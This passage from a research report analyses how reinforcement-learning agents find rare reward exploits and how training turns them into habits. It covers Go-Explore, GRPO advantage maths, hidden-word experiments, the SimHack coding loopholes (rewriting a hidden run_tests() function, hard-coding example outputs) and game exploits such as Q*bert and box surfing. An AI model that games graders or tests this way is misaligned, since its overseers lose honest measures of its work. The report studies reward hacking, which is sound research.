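The same paper contains a good test of whether more trials alone are enough. A simulated robot arm had to put an object on a particular shelf and received a reward only if it succeeded. PPO, a standard RL algorithm with ordinary resets, found no reward in any of its 20 runs of a billion frames each. Go-Explore reliably found successful routes to all four shelves within 20 million frames. Another agent received a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, judged by the same hand-coded description that Go-Explore used,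 and found no reward in two billion frames. Some of Go-Explore's advantage may come from its archive and its style of exploration, but giving PPO 50 times as many frames did not make up the difference.

The weakness illustrated by the lock example appeared in Pitfall, another Atari game. With the shrunken screen, Go-Explore reached about 22 of the 255 rooms and found no reward. Ecoffet and colleagues think this was because many situations look almost identical but require different actions. A version with more shades of grey reached up to 30 rooms before running out of memory. Once the description of each state included the room number, the search found all 255 rooms. *Time-Myopic Go-Explore* (2023) replaced the shrunken screen with a learned estimate of how far apart two states are in time. On Gravitar, its archive held 381 entries after a million frames, compared with 7,376 for the original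 method, and it scored higher.

Returning to saved states can also make it easy to discover an exploit that depends on chance and may be impossible to repeat reliably. Ecoffet and colleagues imagine a robot that must cross a busy highway, with a safe bridge some distance away. Suppose the road has ten lanes and the robot gets across each with probability one half. If it started over after every accident, it would cross about once in 1,024 attempts. If it saved its state after each lane and returned there after an accident, it would cross after about 20 single-lane attempts. But the traffic is different in every new episode, so a robot trained to follow that route would still be run over nearly every time.

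### What the theory guarantees

The main theorem of Mhammedi and colleagues concerns environments too large for an agent to list every state. Under two assumptions, an agent with local simulator access can learn a policy whose average reward is within ε of the best possible, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Leaving out constants and minor factors, the number of episodes it needs is at most

H⁵ C² log(M/δ) / ε⁴,

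where H is the number of steps in an episode, and C and M come from the two assumptions. Doubling the length of an episode multiplies this limit by 32. Doubling the length of the lock, by contrast, squares the number of attempts that random pressing needs.

The learner starts with M candidate functions, one of which is assumed to be exactly right. For every state and action, that function gives the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and acts perfectly from then on. Theorists call this assumption Q*-realizability.

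C measures coverability, or how much the states and actions that different policies reach can differ. For each step, there must be one fixed mix of state-action combinations such that no policy reaches any combination more than C times as often as the mix does. For the lock, C is at most 8, because each step has only two possible states (still on course or already failed) and four buttons.

The algorithm in the proof uses saved states both to return to distant places and to check whether a candidate function's predictions for one step agree with its predictions for the next. To make this check, it returns to the same state many times, takes the same action each time, and averages the results. In a large environment with ordinary resets, an agent may never see exactly the same state twice, so it cannot easily tell a wrong prediction from bad luck. Mhammedi and colleagues use this method to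 show for the first time that an agent can learn in a general class of environments where irrelevant details, such as a changing background, fill most of what it observes.

The reward in the theorem can be a proxy, so the theorem has implications for exploits. If an exploit scores more than ε above all honest behaviour, any policy within ε of the best score has to use it at least some of the time. An agent that meets the assumptions would therefore find such an exploit in far fewer than a trillion attempts. But designers can rarely check those assumptions in a real training environment, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that an agent will find an exploit that scores below the best honest policy.

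The algorithm also reduces only the number of episodes, and it could require an enormous amount of computation. A second algorithm in the paper is more practical but needs stronger assumptions. The theorem does not prove that restoring is necessary. Mhammedi and colleagues only conjecture that ordinary episodes would not be enough under the same two assumptions.

### Saved states in training language-model agents

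Language-model agents usually work in a sandbox, an isolated computer system that a trainer can copy and discard. *Branching Policy Optimization* notes that search methods already branch from intermediate states when a finished model is in use, but training has rarely done so. Its algorithm saves the sandbox partway through an attempt and starts several continuations from there. It chooses where to branch based on how uncertain the model is about what to do next. The trainer can then compare continuations that are identical up to the branching point.

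Other recent work makes saving efficient enough to do constantly. *SPROUT* (2026), a training method for software engineering, records the state of all the files after each of the agent's turns, storing only what has changed, and pairs each save with the matching part of the conversation. *DeltaBox* (2026) saves the sandbox while the agent waits for the model's next response, which hides the delay, and can restore an earlier state within milliseconds.

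Some systems let a language model control the return to earlier states. The agents in *Learning to Explore* (2026) learn to roll back themselves. *Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* (2025) uses an archive like Go-Explore's, but a language model picks the state to revisit. A language model may notice kinds of progress that aren't visible in a shrunken image, possibly including progress towards a loophole.

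These systems are meant to make training better or cheaper, and their effect on exploits is inferred. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 leads a coding agent to a folder containing the grader's files, and one in 100 continuations from there exploits them. Starting from the beginning each time, the agent needs 100,000 attempts on average. If the trainer saves the state when the agent first reaches the folder and branches repeatedly from it, the agent needs about 1,000 attempts to get there and 100 more continuations. The reduction is this large only if the trainer happens to branch at the right place. Branching where the model is uncertain might make that more likely, since an unfamiliar folder could well be such a point, but the branches might equally go to a difficult line of legitimate code.

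### Taking resets away

Resetting a robot's environment outside a simulator can take a lot of work. According to *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning via Subgoal Curricula* (2021), earlier robot-learning projects relied on hand-designed controllers or human supervision to put everything back between episodes. Nguyen and Cheng (2023), in *Provable Reset-free Reinforcement Learning by No-Regret Reduction*, call this burden a key reason why RL has had limited use in the real world. In a class of environments with a simple linear structure, their algorithm provably learns to perform well while needing resets less and less often. Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2024), in *Reset-free Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, reduce the need for human help by having the agent learn a model of its environment and direct its practice towards states that matter for the task.

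*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trains an agent with two policies, one for doing the task and one for undoing it. The second policy also estimates whether the agent could still get back to the start. If the estimate is too low, the agent abandons the attempt before doing something irreversible. This greatly reduced the number of manual resets. It should also prevent the agent from finding some exploits, since an agent that avoids every irreversible step can't find a loophole that requires one.

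Live systems, such as a shop's website or a company's accounts, are harder still to search. A failed attempt can alert a fraud team, lock an account or prompt someone to fix the flaw, so each failure can raise q or lower p for later attempts. Losing resets therefore matters most for exploits that take many damaging or suspicious failures to find. Exploits that require a long, exact sequence of actions also become much harder to find, unless the agent can return to points partway through the sequence by its own actions.

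Short and harmless exploits hardly depend on resets. An AI judge that accepts a lone "{" as a correct answer keeps no record of the answers it rejected, so every new question is a fresh attempt. Saved states would not make that exploit easier to find either, because a one-character answer has no intermediate steps to return to. The agent steering the CoastRunners boat could also have found the lagoon without restarting the race, since the targets kept reappearing as the boat circled.

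Resets can also prevent some exploits. Without them, an agent could save the correct answers in a folder during one attempt and find them there in the next. A complete reset deletes the saved answers. But restoring the files in a sandbox does not undo what the agent did outside it, so any answers it uploaded to another server would still be there.

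## How one lucky episode becomes a habit

If an agent finds an exploit but training hardly changes the policy, the agent has to find the exploit again after the next reset. For the exploit to become a habit, training has to raise its per-episode probability, p, faster than the rest of the agent's learning lowers it. Whether this happens depends on the learning rule and on how well the agent was already doing at the task.

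### One training update

Most language models that learn from automatic graders train with group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close relative of it. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analyses the simplest case, where the grader gives each answer either 1 or 0. A round of training has four steps:

1. Pick a task and let the current policy attempt it several times, say 16.
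2. Grade each of the 16 rollouts.
3. Subtract the group's average reward from each rollout's reward, and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the rollout's advantage.
4. Adjust the policy so that rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to its size.

Two mechanisms limit how much one round can change the policy. Clipping removes the incentive to move a probability more than a fixed fraction from its value at the start of the round, and a penalty discourages large departures from the original model.

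If a share s of the group earns the reward, each success gets an advantage of √((1 − s)/s) and each failure gets −√(s/(1 − s)). A single success in 16 therefore gets √15, or about 3.9. The table shows how the advantage of one exploit depends on the other episodes in its group.

| The other 15 rollouts | Advantage of the exploit | Advantage of each honest success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
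| 15 failures | 3.9 | – | −0.26 |
| 8 honest successes with the same reward, 7 failures | 0.88 | 0.88 | −1.1 |
| 15 honest successes with the same reward | 0 | 0 | – |
| 15 honest successes with a lower reward | 3.9 | −0.26 | – |

When all 16 rollouts earn the same reward, none is above average and the group has no effect. Prime Intellect's hosted training service drops such rollouts by default before they reach the trainer, according to its guide *Advanced Configurations*.

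In the last row, the grader scores the exploit above the honest solutions, so training makes 15 good solutions less likely. The size of the gap makes almost no difference, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. An exploit worth 1.01 among honest solutions worth 1.00 gets the same advantage of 3.9 as an exploit worth 2.

An exploit becomes more common only if it earns more than the policy's average reward on that task. If the model nearly always fails the task, any exploit that works scores well above that average. If the model solves the task half the time, an equally rewarded exploit becomes more common relative to failed attempts, but it gets no more credit than the honest solutions, which greatly outnumber it. If the model always solves the task, the exploit has to score higher than honest solutions to gain anything.

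Mroueh's analysis leads to a similar conclusion for a whole training run. Mroueh assumes that each round finds the best policy, given the penalty for drifting from the original model. That policy multiplies the original probability of every rewarded answer by the same factor. Suppose training continues until nearly every answer earns the reward. If the model first solved a task honestly 10 percent of the time and exploited the grader 0.1 percent of the time, honest solutions will still outnumber exploits by 100 to 1. If it never solved the task honestly, nearly every answer will be an exploit. Mroueh also proves that the total probability of a rewarded answer is higher at the end of training than at the start. The proof uses exact averages, so it doesn't address how training first finds the exploit.

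### Losing an exploit before it spreads

An update can raise an exploit's probability only if the exploit is in the batch. Suppose the exploit's probability per episode, p, is 10⁻⁴ and each update uses 256 episodes, so the exploit turns up in about one update out of 39. If each update without it lowers p by 1 percent, p falls by about a third between appearances. A single lucky episode then has to raise p by nearly half to return it to its earlier value.

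*F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) explains why p can fall like this. The paper is about training losing rare correct solutions, but its mathematics also applies to exploits, because the grader scores a successful exploit as correct. Updates on a mostly successful batch raise the probability of the solutions in it. Probabilities must add up to one, so the probability of anything absent from the batch tends to fall. For example, if honest solutions go from 50 to 90 percent of attempts and everything else shrinks in proportion, an exploit at 1 percent drops to 0.2 percent.

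The group size matters in a slightly odd way. Let s again be the chance that a rollout earns the reward, now including the exploit's own share p. The chance that a group of N rollouts changes the policy without containing the exploit is

(1 − p)ᴺ − (s − p)ᴺ − (1 − s)ᴺ.

The first term is the chance that the exploit is absent. The other two remove the cases in which every rollout is an honest success or every rollout fails, since those groups have no effect on training. With s at 50 percent and p at 1 percent, the result is 49 percent for groups of 2, 92 percent for groups of 8, 85 percent for groups of 16 and 8 percent for groups of 256. Groups of intermediate size, which are the practical ones to run, are the most likely to train the exploit away, because very small groups often have no effect and very large ones usually include the exploit.

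Plyusov and colleagues saw the same pattern in a simulated policy with 128,000 possible actions, 10,000 of them correct. The total probability of a correct action rose at every group size, but at intermediate sizes most correct actions became less likely while a few came to dominate.

One remedy is to shrink the update for groups in which most rollouts succeed. With groups of eight rollouts, this raised the share of mathematics problems that a 7-billion-parameter model could solve at least once in 256 tries from 64.1 to 70.3 percent. The method depends only on success rates, so it would presumably preserve rare exploits too.

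### Two laws of growth

The learning rule strongly affects how long a rare exploit takes to spread. Suppose the policy has only two behaviours, an exploit it chooses with probability p and an honest one it chooses with probability 1 − p, and the exploit earns Δ more reward. The average reward is then Δp above the honest reward, so the exploit's reward is Δ(1 − p) above average.

Under natural policy gradient, each update multiplies a behaviour's probability by a factor that depends on its advantage. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) identifies this with a classical algorithm called multiplicative weights. In very small steps it becomes the replicator equation, which biologists use for the spread of a successful type through a population. The exploit's share grows in proportion to itself and to its lead over the average:

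dp/dt = Δp(1 − p).

The exploit's share of episodes grows logistically. If it starts at p₀, it reaches half after a time of ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)/Δ, so an exploit that starts out a thousand times rarer takes only about 7/Δ longer.

Plain softmax policy gradient is much slower when p is small. The policy gives each behaviour a score, called a logit, and the behaviour's probability is proportional to e raised to that score. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, point out that each score moves at a rate multiplied by the behaviour's own probability. The exploit's score therefore rises at a rate of Δp(1 − p), while the honest score falls at the same rate. The gap between them grows at 2Δp(1 − p), which gives

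dp/dt = 2Δp²(1 − p)².

The extra factor of p means that a rare exploit barely moves. The time to reach half is now about 1/(2Δp₀).

| Starting share | Time to half, logistic law | Time to half, plain softmax law |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 6.6 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 54 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 506 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 13.8 | 500,000 |

The times are for Δ = 1, and one unit of time is a fixed number of updates that depends on the learning rate.

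*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei et al., 2020) gives an example with three actions, with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. A policy that starts with a 5 percent chance of choosing the best action and a 1 percent chance of choosing the second-best is close to the best policy after 100 updates. If those probabilities are swapped, the policy first settles on the second-best action and needs more than 7,000 updates to leave it. If the best action were an exploit and the second-best an intended solution, many training runs would end before the exploit took over. These calculations use the exact average update, but *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) reports the same sensitivity to the starting point and the same long plateaus when the policy learns from samples.

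GRPO falls between the two laws. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that with 0/1 rewards and large groups, GRPO roughly maximises the arcsine of √p, while plain policy gradient maximises p itself. In the two-behaviour model, if only the exploit is rewarded, its probability therefore takes about 1/√p₀ units of time to reach one half, or 1,000 units for a p₀ of 10⁻⁶.

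Small groups weaken that effect. In a group of 16, a lone success gets an advantage of √15, or about 3.9, however rare it is. An exploit much rarer than one in 16 therefore follows the plain law again, but about 3.9 times as fast. Some newer methods reinforce rare successes more strongly. Prime Intellect's *Training*, the guide to its open-source trainer, describes a variant called MaxRL that divides by the group's average reward instead of its standard deviation, which gives a single success in 16 an advantage of 15.

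Both laws describe average updates and leave out the wait for the first rewarded episode, which is about 1/p episodes under any learning rule. Davis and Recht note that no version of policy gradient can make progress if the model never produces a rewarded answer. Practice on other tasks can also raise or lower p, and the laws leave out this effect too.

### Planted words

In Prime Intellect's experiments of May 2026, a small language model earned a hidden reward for using a particular word. The results give some idea of which law is closer. The researchers trained the model separately on each of six words, and the prompt for the forest stories included no other requirements that could compete with the hidden reward.

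The table adds two predictions. Each law has one free constant, the number of training steps per unit of time, set here to match the result for "forgotten".

| Word | Rate before training | Equivalent count out of 640 | Steps to 50% | Logistic law | Plain softmax law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 535 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 50 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 10 | 18 | 18 | 47 |
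| Ocean | 0.47% | 3 | 44 | 24 | 147 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 2 | 45 | 26 | 218 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 1 | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) | 29 | 431 |

The logistic law gets "midnight" right but is too fast for the three rarest words, while the plain law is too slow throughout. This is roughly what we would expect from GRPO, but the rarest words are weak evidence. If the rates do come from 640 sampled stories, a single occurrence of "Tuesday" is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.004 to 0.9 percent, so we can't be confident that "Tuesday" started out rarer than "copper".

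Judging by the figures, the relationship between rarity and delay seems to steepen below 1 percent, although Prime Intellect describes it as flattening. Each halving of the starting rate added about three steps between "forgotten" and "midnight", and about 15 between "midnight" and "ocean".

Rewarding one word also changed the rest of the stories. After training on "Tuesday", the share of stories containing "iron" rose by 20 percentage points, "seven" by 12 and "river" by 10. Each update reinforces the whole rollout, so whatever tends to appear with the exploit becomes more common too. Rewarding "copper" had almost no such effect, probably because the word fits easily into a forest story.

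### How task difficulty changes the speed

In another set of runs the hidden word was "silver", and the model also earned a visible reward for following instructions. One prompt asked for a short piece about exercise in exactly five sentences, all in lower case and without commas. The researchers used the same prompts in every run but varied how the visible reward counted these requirements.

| What the visible reward required | Visible reward during training | Steps until half the answers contained "silver" |
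|---|---|---|
| Passing every check | stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Passing the easiest check | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Passing any one check | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| All checks, averaged | rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Seven checks, averaged | rose from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

The exploit spread fastest when the visible task was hopeless, and slowest when the model could steadily improve at it. This follows from the advantage formula. If all 16 rollouts get the same visible score, the hidden word accounts for all the variation in reward, and a single rollout containing it gets the full advantage of 3.9. But if visible scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 and the word makes up a fifth of the total reward, the word adds only about 0.8 to a rollout's advantage, and training mostly reinforces performance on the visible task.

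The researchers tried to block the exploit by adding a rule against the letter "v", which appears in the hidden word "silver". The rule also excluded many ordinary words, so the visible score stopped improving early and "silver" spread faster.

A direct warning also backfired. The exploit took off at step 41 when the prompt told the model not to write about metals or metallic colours, compared with step 64 when there was no extra instruction. Prime Intellect tentatively suggests that mentioning metals made "silver" more likely, which in this report's terms means a higher starting p. The exploit also took off sooner with the warning in a larger model with 3 billion parameters, at step 53 instead of 66. Prime Intellect gives only one figure per setting, so small differences, such as 47 versus 51 steps, could easily be chance.

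### Is there a rarity floor?

Prime Intellect's claim that there is "no rarity floor" is plausible as a statement about average updates, because under both growth laws any exploit with a positive p and a positive Δ eventually becomes dominant. Prime Intellect adds conditions, including that the hidden reward must vary within a batch and that the visible task must not dominate the update.

The statement goes well beyond the data when applied to real training runs. Prime Intellect's guide to its hosted service defines batch size as the number of rollouts in each training batch, so a run of 100 steps with a batch size of 128 contains 12,800 rollouts. The guide to the open-source trainer defines batch size as the number of tasks per step, each with its own group of rollouts, which would make the total several times larger. The first definition probably applies here, because the company invited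 readers to repeat the experiments on its hosted service.

With 12,800 rollouts, a run has a 1.3 percent chance of containing an exploit whose p stays at 10⁻⁶. With eight times as many, the chance is about 10 percent. The experiments also can't show how quickly such an exploit would spread once found. With the constants from the word table, it would grow from 10⁻⁶ to half of all rollouts in about 62 steps under the logistic law and about 660,000 under the plain law. Every run has a practical floor on p, below which the agent probably won't find and amplify the exploit before training stops.

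### What 325 coding runs add

*SimHack*, from October 2026, reports a much larger test. Deng and colleagues trained two small models with GRPO on programming problems that contained one of two loopholes. In one version, the prompt said that a function called run_tests() would check the solution but didn't show the function, so the model could write its own version and pass. In the other, the model could pass by hard-coding the answers to examples in the prompt. Deng and colleagues define onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts exploit the loophole.

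Passing through a loophole received the same reward as solving the problem. GRPO scores each attempt relative to other attempts at the same problem, so such an exploit should spread mainly on problems that the model can't solve. Consistent with this, runs that began with the easiest problems reached onset earlier than many others. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems until late, when few honest solutions compete with the exploit.

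Most runs used 16 rollouts per problem, and some used 32 or 64. More rollouts could make onset earlier, because a larger group is more likely to contain a rare exploit. If the exploit is the group's only success, it also gets a larger advantage (√63, or about 7.9, in a group of 64). But onset is measured in steps, and a step with 64 rollouts per problem uses four times as many episodes as one with 16, so earlier onset doesn't necessarily mean that the exploit needed fewer episodes to spread.

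The starting rate of hacking did not predict onset by itself. The learning rate and the order of problems also made a large difference to the same policy, and the kind of exploit mattered too. In the hard-coding runs, many early answers passed the examples with a faulty algorithm and far fewer listed the expected outputs, but listing the outputs eventually took over. This is probably because listing the outputs works on almost any problem with visible examples, while a faulty algorithm passes only by luck. Learning to list them on one problem therefore makes it more likely on the others.

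Chance also played a large part in when the growth began. Deng and colleagues ran each of eight training recipes ten times and repeatedly split the runs into two groups of five. The two groups' median onsets differed by 24 percent on average, and by 45 percent for the recipe that left the most hackable problems until last. Such variation would be expected if a few early discoveries decide how soon the growth begins, and it makes a single run a poor guide to how dangerous a loophole is.

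SimHack is a simulator that predicts onset without running the full training. For every problem, it tracks the chances of a correct answer, a hack and anything else. It draws simulated rollouts from these chances, then updates the chances using rules fitted to a few real runs. The rules include the influence of one problem on another. Its predictions of median onset were off by 11 percent on average. The researchers used SimHack to choose four problem orders from a set they had designed by hand, then trained real models on them. On average, onset took 96.6 percent more steps than with four ordinary orders. This gave the models more time for honest learning, but the exploit still existed and still earned full reward.

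### After the habit forms

Correcting the reward can suppress an exploit quickly, but the exploit may return quickly if the flawed reward is restored. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model against tests with known flaws. The model took 164 steps to reach a sustained hacking rate of 25 percent. At about step 180, when the rate was 40 percent, the researchers switched one copy to a correct reward. Its rate fell to 6 percent within 20 steps and later to 3 percent. After 80 steps they restored the flawed tests, and hacking returned to 25 percent in 22 steps.

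Beigi and colleagues link the exploits' fast return to something the model had retained, since it could still explain them when asked. They may well be right, but the 3 percent exploit rate that remained could account for much of the speed. Under the plain softmax law, climbing from 3 to 25 percent is about seven and a half times as fast as climbing from 0.4 to 25 percent, which matches the ratio of 164 steps to 22. After the first round of training, the exploit was no longer rare, so the model didn't need a lucky episode to find it again.

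## Exploits found in video games and physics simulators

Many of the best-known exploits come from video games and physics simulators. People usually describe the trick but leave out how many episodes it took to find, how many training runs found it, and whether anyone already knew about it, so readers can easily mistake a surprising exploit for a rare one.

### Q*bert

In the Atari game Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colours while avoiding enemies. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained agents on this and seven other Atari games with an evolution strategy, a kind of method that dates from the 1970s. It calculates no policy gradient, but it too learns from the scores of complete episodes, and the game restarts after each one. An iteration has four steps:

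1. Make 798 variants of the current policy, a neural network, by adding small random changes to its 1.7 million parameters.
2. Let each variant play one episode.
3. Rank the variants by score.
4. Take a weighted average of the best 50 as the next policy.

A variant's weight in the average depends only on its rank, so the top variant counts for 8.2 percent whether it won by ten points or by a million. If only one variant finds a high-scoring exploit, the other 49 still make up more than nine tenths of the next policy, which may not repeat the exploit.

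One run did learn to use a bug. Its policy completes the first level and then keeps jumping from platform to platform, apparently at random. The game should move to the second level, but the platforms start to blink and the score climbs to nearly a million before the episode's time limit. The previous state of the art was about 24,000, according to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of stories about evolutionary search.

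The near-million score comes from the best games of the best run. Chrabaszcz and colleagues ran the training three times and tested each final policy in 30 games. The three policies averaged about 263,000, 16,700 and 5,100 points. The best policy's average comes almost entirely from eight games with scores of nearly a million each, and it scored low in the other 22.

The policy probably failed so often because it had learned something close to a fixed sequence of moves. It always takes the action it rates highest, and the standard Atari emulator is fully deterministic, as Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde point out in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019). The 30 test games therefore differed mainly in how many idle actions, up to 30, the agent took at the start. Toromanoff and colleagues recommend making the emulator repeat the agent's previous action a quarter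 of the time, which sharply lowers the scores of agents that rely on memorised sequences.

The number of episodes is only roughly known. Each run had time for up to a few thousand iterations, and a thousand iterations is about 800,000 episodes. A fifth of the way through training, none of the three runs averaged more than 8,000 points, so the run that used the bug presumably learned it later. Three more runs, with a specialised evolution strategy from OpenAI, finished with averages between 4,300 and 12,775. A single game with a score near a million would have added over 30,000 to a 30-game average, so none of these three runs used the bug in testing. One run in six therefore used it, and if all six had the same chance of learning it, that chance could be anywhere from 0.4 to 64 percent.

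The agents also learned a trick that is easy to confuse with the blinking-platform bug. The agent waits until an enemy is right beside it and then jumps off the pyramid. The enemy follows and dies, and the agent collects the points and repeats the trick. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the agent loses a life but earns enough points to win a new one. Lehman and colleagues instead write that the game fails to count the agent's death, and call this an already known bug. Baiting an enemy earns points the first time an agent does it, so this trick was probably much easier to find than the blinking platforms.

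### Had players seen the Q*bert bug before?

The BBC's _AI finds novel way to beat classic Q*bert Atari video game_ reports that no human player was known to have found these tricks. Warren Davis, who worked on the original arcade game, told the BBC that the blinking platforms didn't look right. He also said that he didn't know the Atari version's code and wouldn't expect the arcade version to behave the same way.

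Atari players soon contradicted the claim. In a thread that mckafka99 (2018) started on the AtariAge forum, a player called FujiSkunk recalled triggering the blinking glitch often enough to recognise it as a bug, though never reliably. FujiSkunk used to tug at the joystick during the end-of-level bonus to start moving as soon as the next level began. The glitch always surprised FujiSkunk, who died in the game before making any use of it and never noticed the extra points. In another thread, started by LS650 (2018), a second player remembered seeing the glitch once on a real console. Both players wrote after the video of the agent came out, so their memories may not be reliable. But by the end of March 2018, a third player had followed the agent's route on a real console and reproduced the glitch, which shows that the emulator did not cause it.

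FujiSkunk also described two ways of luring the enemy off the pyramid, one of which worked every time without the player losing a life. People had therefore known about baiting for some time. Human players could also reach a score of a million. Toromanoff and colleagues list a human record of 2.4 million for the Atari version, although the score alone doesn't show how the player earned it.

If FujiSkunk's memory is right, FujiSkunk triggered the blinking bug several times while playing for fun, so its per-episode probability, p, can't have been tiny for someone with that habit of tugging the joystick. FujiSkunk missed the extra points, but the evolution strategy recorded the score of every episode, so the behaviour could spread without anyone noticing them. The fan-made Atari Compendium now credits the three researchers with the discovery.

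Nobody seems to have confirmed the cause. In 2020 a contributor to LS650's thread suggested, without having tested it, that the enemy can end up in a row below the pyramid, where the game keeps writing its position over the timer that should end the level.

### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) had two teams of simulated agents play hide-and-seek. The hiders earned reward while they were all out of sight, and the seekers earned it when they could see a hider. The play area contained walls, ramps and movable boxes, and either team could lock an object so that the other couldn't move it. The agents learned to use these objects even though they got no reward for doing so.

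The table shows the approximate number of episodes before each new strategy became established, and how long a group of people would need to play that many games at one game a minute without stopping.

| New strategy | Episodes so far | At one minute per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Hiders build shelters from boxes | 25 million | 48 years |
| Seekers climb in over ramps | 100 million | 190 years |
| Hiders lock the ramps far away | 110 million | 210 years |
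| Seekers "surf" on boxes | 380 million | 720 years |

Baker and colleagues had expected no new strategies after the hiders learned to lock the ramps, so box surfing surprised them. A seeker drags a box to a locked ramp, climbs the ramp, steps onto the box and rides it to the hiders' shelter. This works because an agent's movement action pushes it along even when it isn't touching the ground. If the agent is holding the box underneath it, the box moves too. The hiders eventually responded by locking every box before building their shelter.

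The 720 years show the scale of the search, but they exaggerate how rare box surfing was. The agents began with random behaviour and had to learn to chase, hide and build along the way, while a person who already knows how to climb a ramp might discover surfing in an afternoon of playing with the controls. The seekers also had little use for surfing until the hiders started locking the ramps away, about 270 million episodes before surfing became established. Some seeker may have ridden a box long before the 380 million episode mark, which is when surfing had become a habit.

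One run reached the locked-ramp stage after 132.3 million episodes, which took 34 hours. At that speed, 380 million episodes would take only about four days.

Batch size mattered as well as the number of episodes. Runs with half the default batch size needed only slightly more episodes to reach the locked-ramp stage, but runs with a quarter or an eighth of the default never reached it. With the smaller batches, new tricks may have disappeared before they could spread, though Baker and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

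Variety in the starting positions also mattered. With random walls, random objects and teams of one to three agents, all six stages appeared, from simple chasing to locking every box. Only four stages appeared without walls, and only two appeared when each team also had just one agent. Some random layouts probably put a box or a ramp close to where a useful trick begins, which would help much as restoring a saved state does.

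Baker and colleagues also saw hiders run out of the play area using boxes as shields, and saw agents exploit inaccuracies in the simulated physics. They don't give episode counts for these exploits.

### The same game with a pretrained agent

Seven years later, a language model learned some of the same strategies in a few dozen games. In *AgentGarten*, Chi, Miao and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra play a version of hide-and-seek with one hider and one seeker. The agents saw only video images and acted by writing short programs. After every round of five games, each side reviewed its own play and added notes to a "playbook" for the next round. The hider had built a shelter by round 4, within 20 games, and the seeker had used a ramp to cross a wall by round 10, within 50 games.

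Chi and colleagues warn against reading this as a ratio of learning efficiency. The 2019 agents started with no prior knowledge, while GPT-6 Astra already knew about walls, ramps and hiding. It may also have read about the widely publicised 2019 experiment, a possibility Chi and colleagues don't examine. Either kind of knowledge would raise p from the start.

However, shelters and ramps are legitimate strategies, and the results include no box surfing. General knowledge should help least with finding an exploit like box surfing, because nobody can drag a box while standing on it in the real world. A language model might still suggest it if given the simulator's code or a description of the earlier exploit.

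### Evolved creatures and a simulated aircraft

Several stories in Lehman and colleagues' collection show that evolutionary search was already exploiting simulators in the 1990s. In 1994, Karl Sims bred virtual creatures made of connected blocks, keeping the ones that moved best and varying them at random. His simulator calculated movement in small time steps, and its errors built up when something moved fast. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts so that these errors added energy, which let them swim at impossible speeds. Creatures bred for jumping exploited an error in the collision code that threw them into the air when two corners of their own body touched in a certain way.

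Nick Cheney and colleagues bred soft robots in a simulator that saved computing time by using longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells. In one long time step, their lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed the cells out with a strong upward force, which let the robots vibrate quickly across the floor. This exploit may have been easy to reach in stages, if each lost cell made the time step a little longer and the push a little stronger.

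In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved a controller for the cable that stops an aircraft landing on a carrier. A good controller had to brake quickly without putting too much force on the aircraft or the pilot. Feldt expected this to take many generations, but controllers with nearly perfect scores appeared almost immediately. They applied so much force that its value became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, so the scoring program treated the landing as perfectly gentle.

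Of the three exploits, Feldt's has the clearest evidence about rarity, and it was not rare. Any enormous force might set off the overflow, so the search had many ways to find it. A random search could find it within minutes, but an engineer would be unlikely to because no sensible design applies that much force. The collision error in Sims's simulator sounds harder to trigger, but the collection doesn't include the number of creatures he tested before one triggered it.

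### What collections of exploits leave out

Lehman and colleagues gathered their stories by writing to researchers' mailing lists. They received 90 submissions and picked 32 as a "greatest hits" collection. The stories show that exploits turn up in many kinds of simulator, but not how often. If another simulator had the same collision error as Sims's and no creature ever triggered it, its owner had no story to send in. We also can't tell from the collection how many runs in a simulator with a known flaw failed to find it.

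Collections also miss many exploits that agents found. According to Lehman and colleagues, researchers often fix the bug and carry on with the experiment, and the story survives only by word of mouth. The total number of exploits is therefore surely much higher than the published lists suggest. Agents could still be finding only a small share of the flaws that exist, and there is no way to estimate that share from the lists.

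Flaws that hurt the agent are especially likely to stay hidden. Training gives an agent no reason to repeat behaviour that loses it points, so these flaws would never appear in a list of exploits. In the Atari version of Montezuma's Revenge, the score overflows at a million, and the agent receives this as a loss of a million points. Ecoffet and colleagues found the flaw only because their Go-Explore agents were the first to score that high. Toromanoff and colleagues met the same problem in three other games and found that BattleZone could freeze permanently. They write that they discovered such freezes by chance and that other games probably have them.

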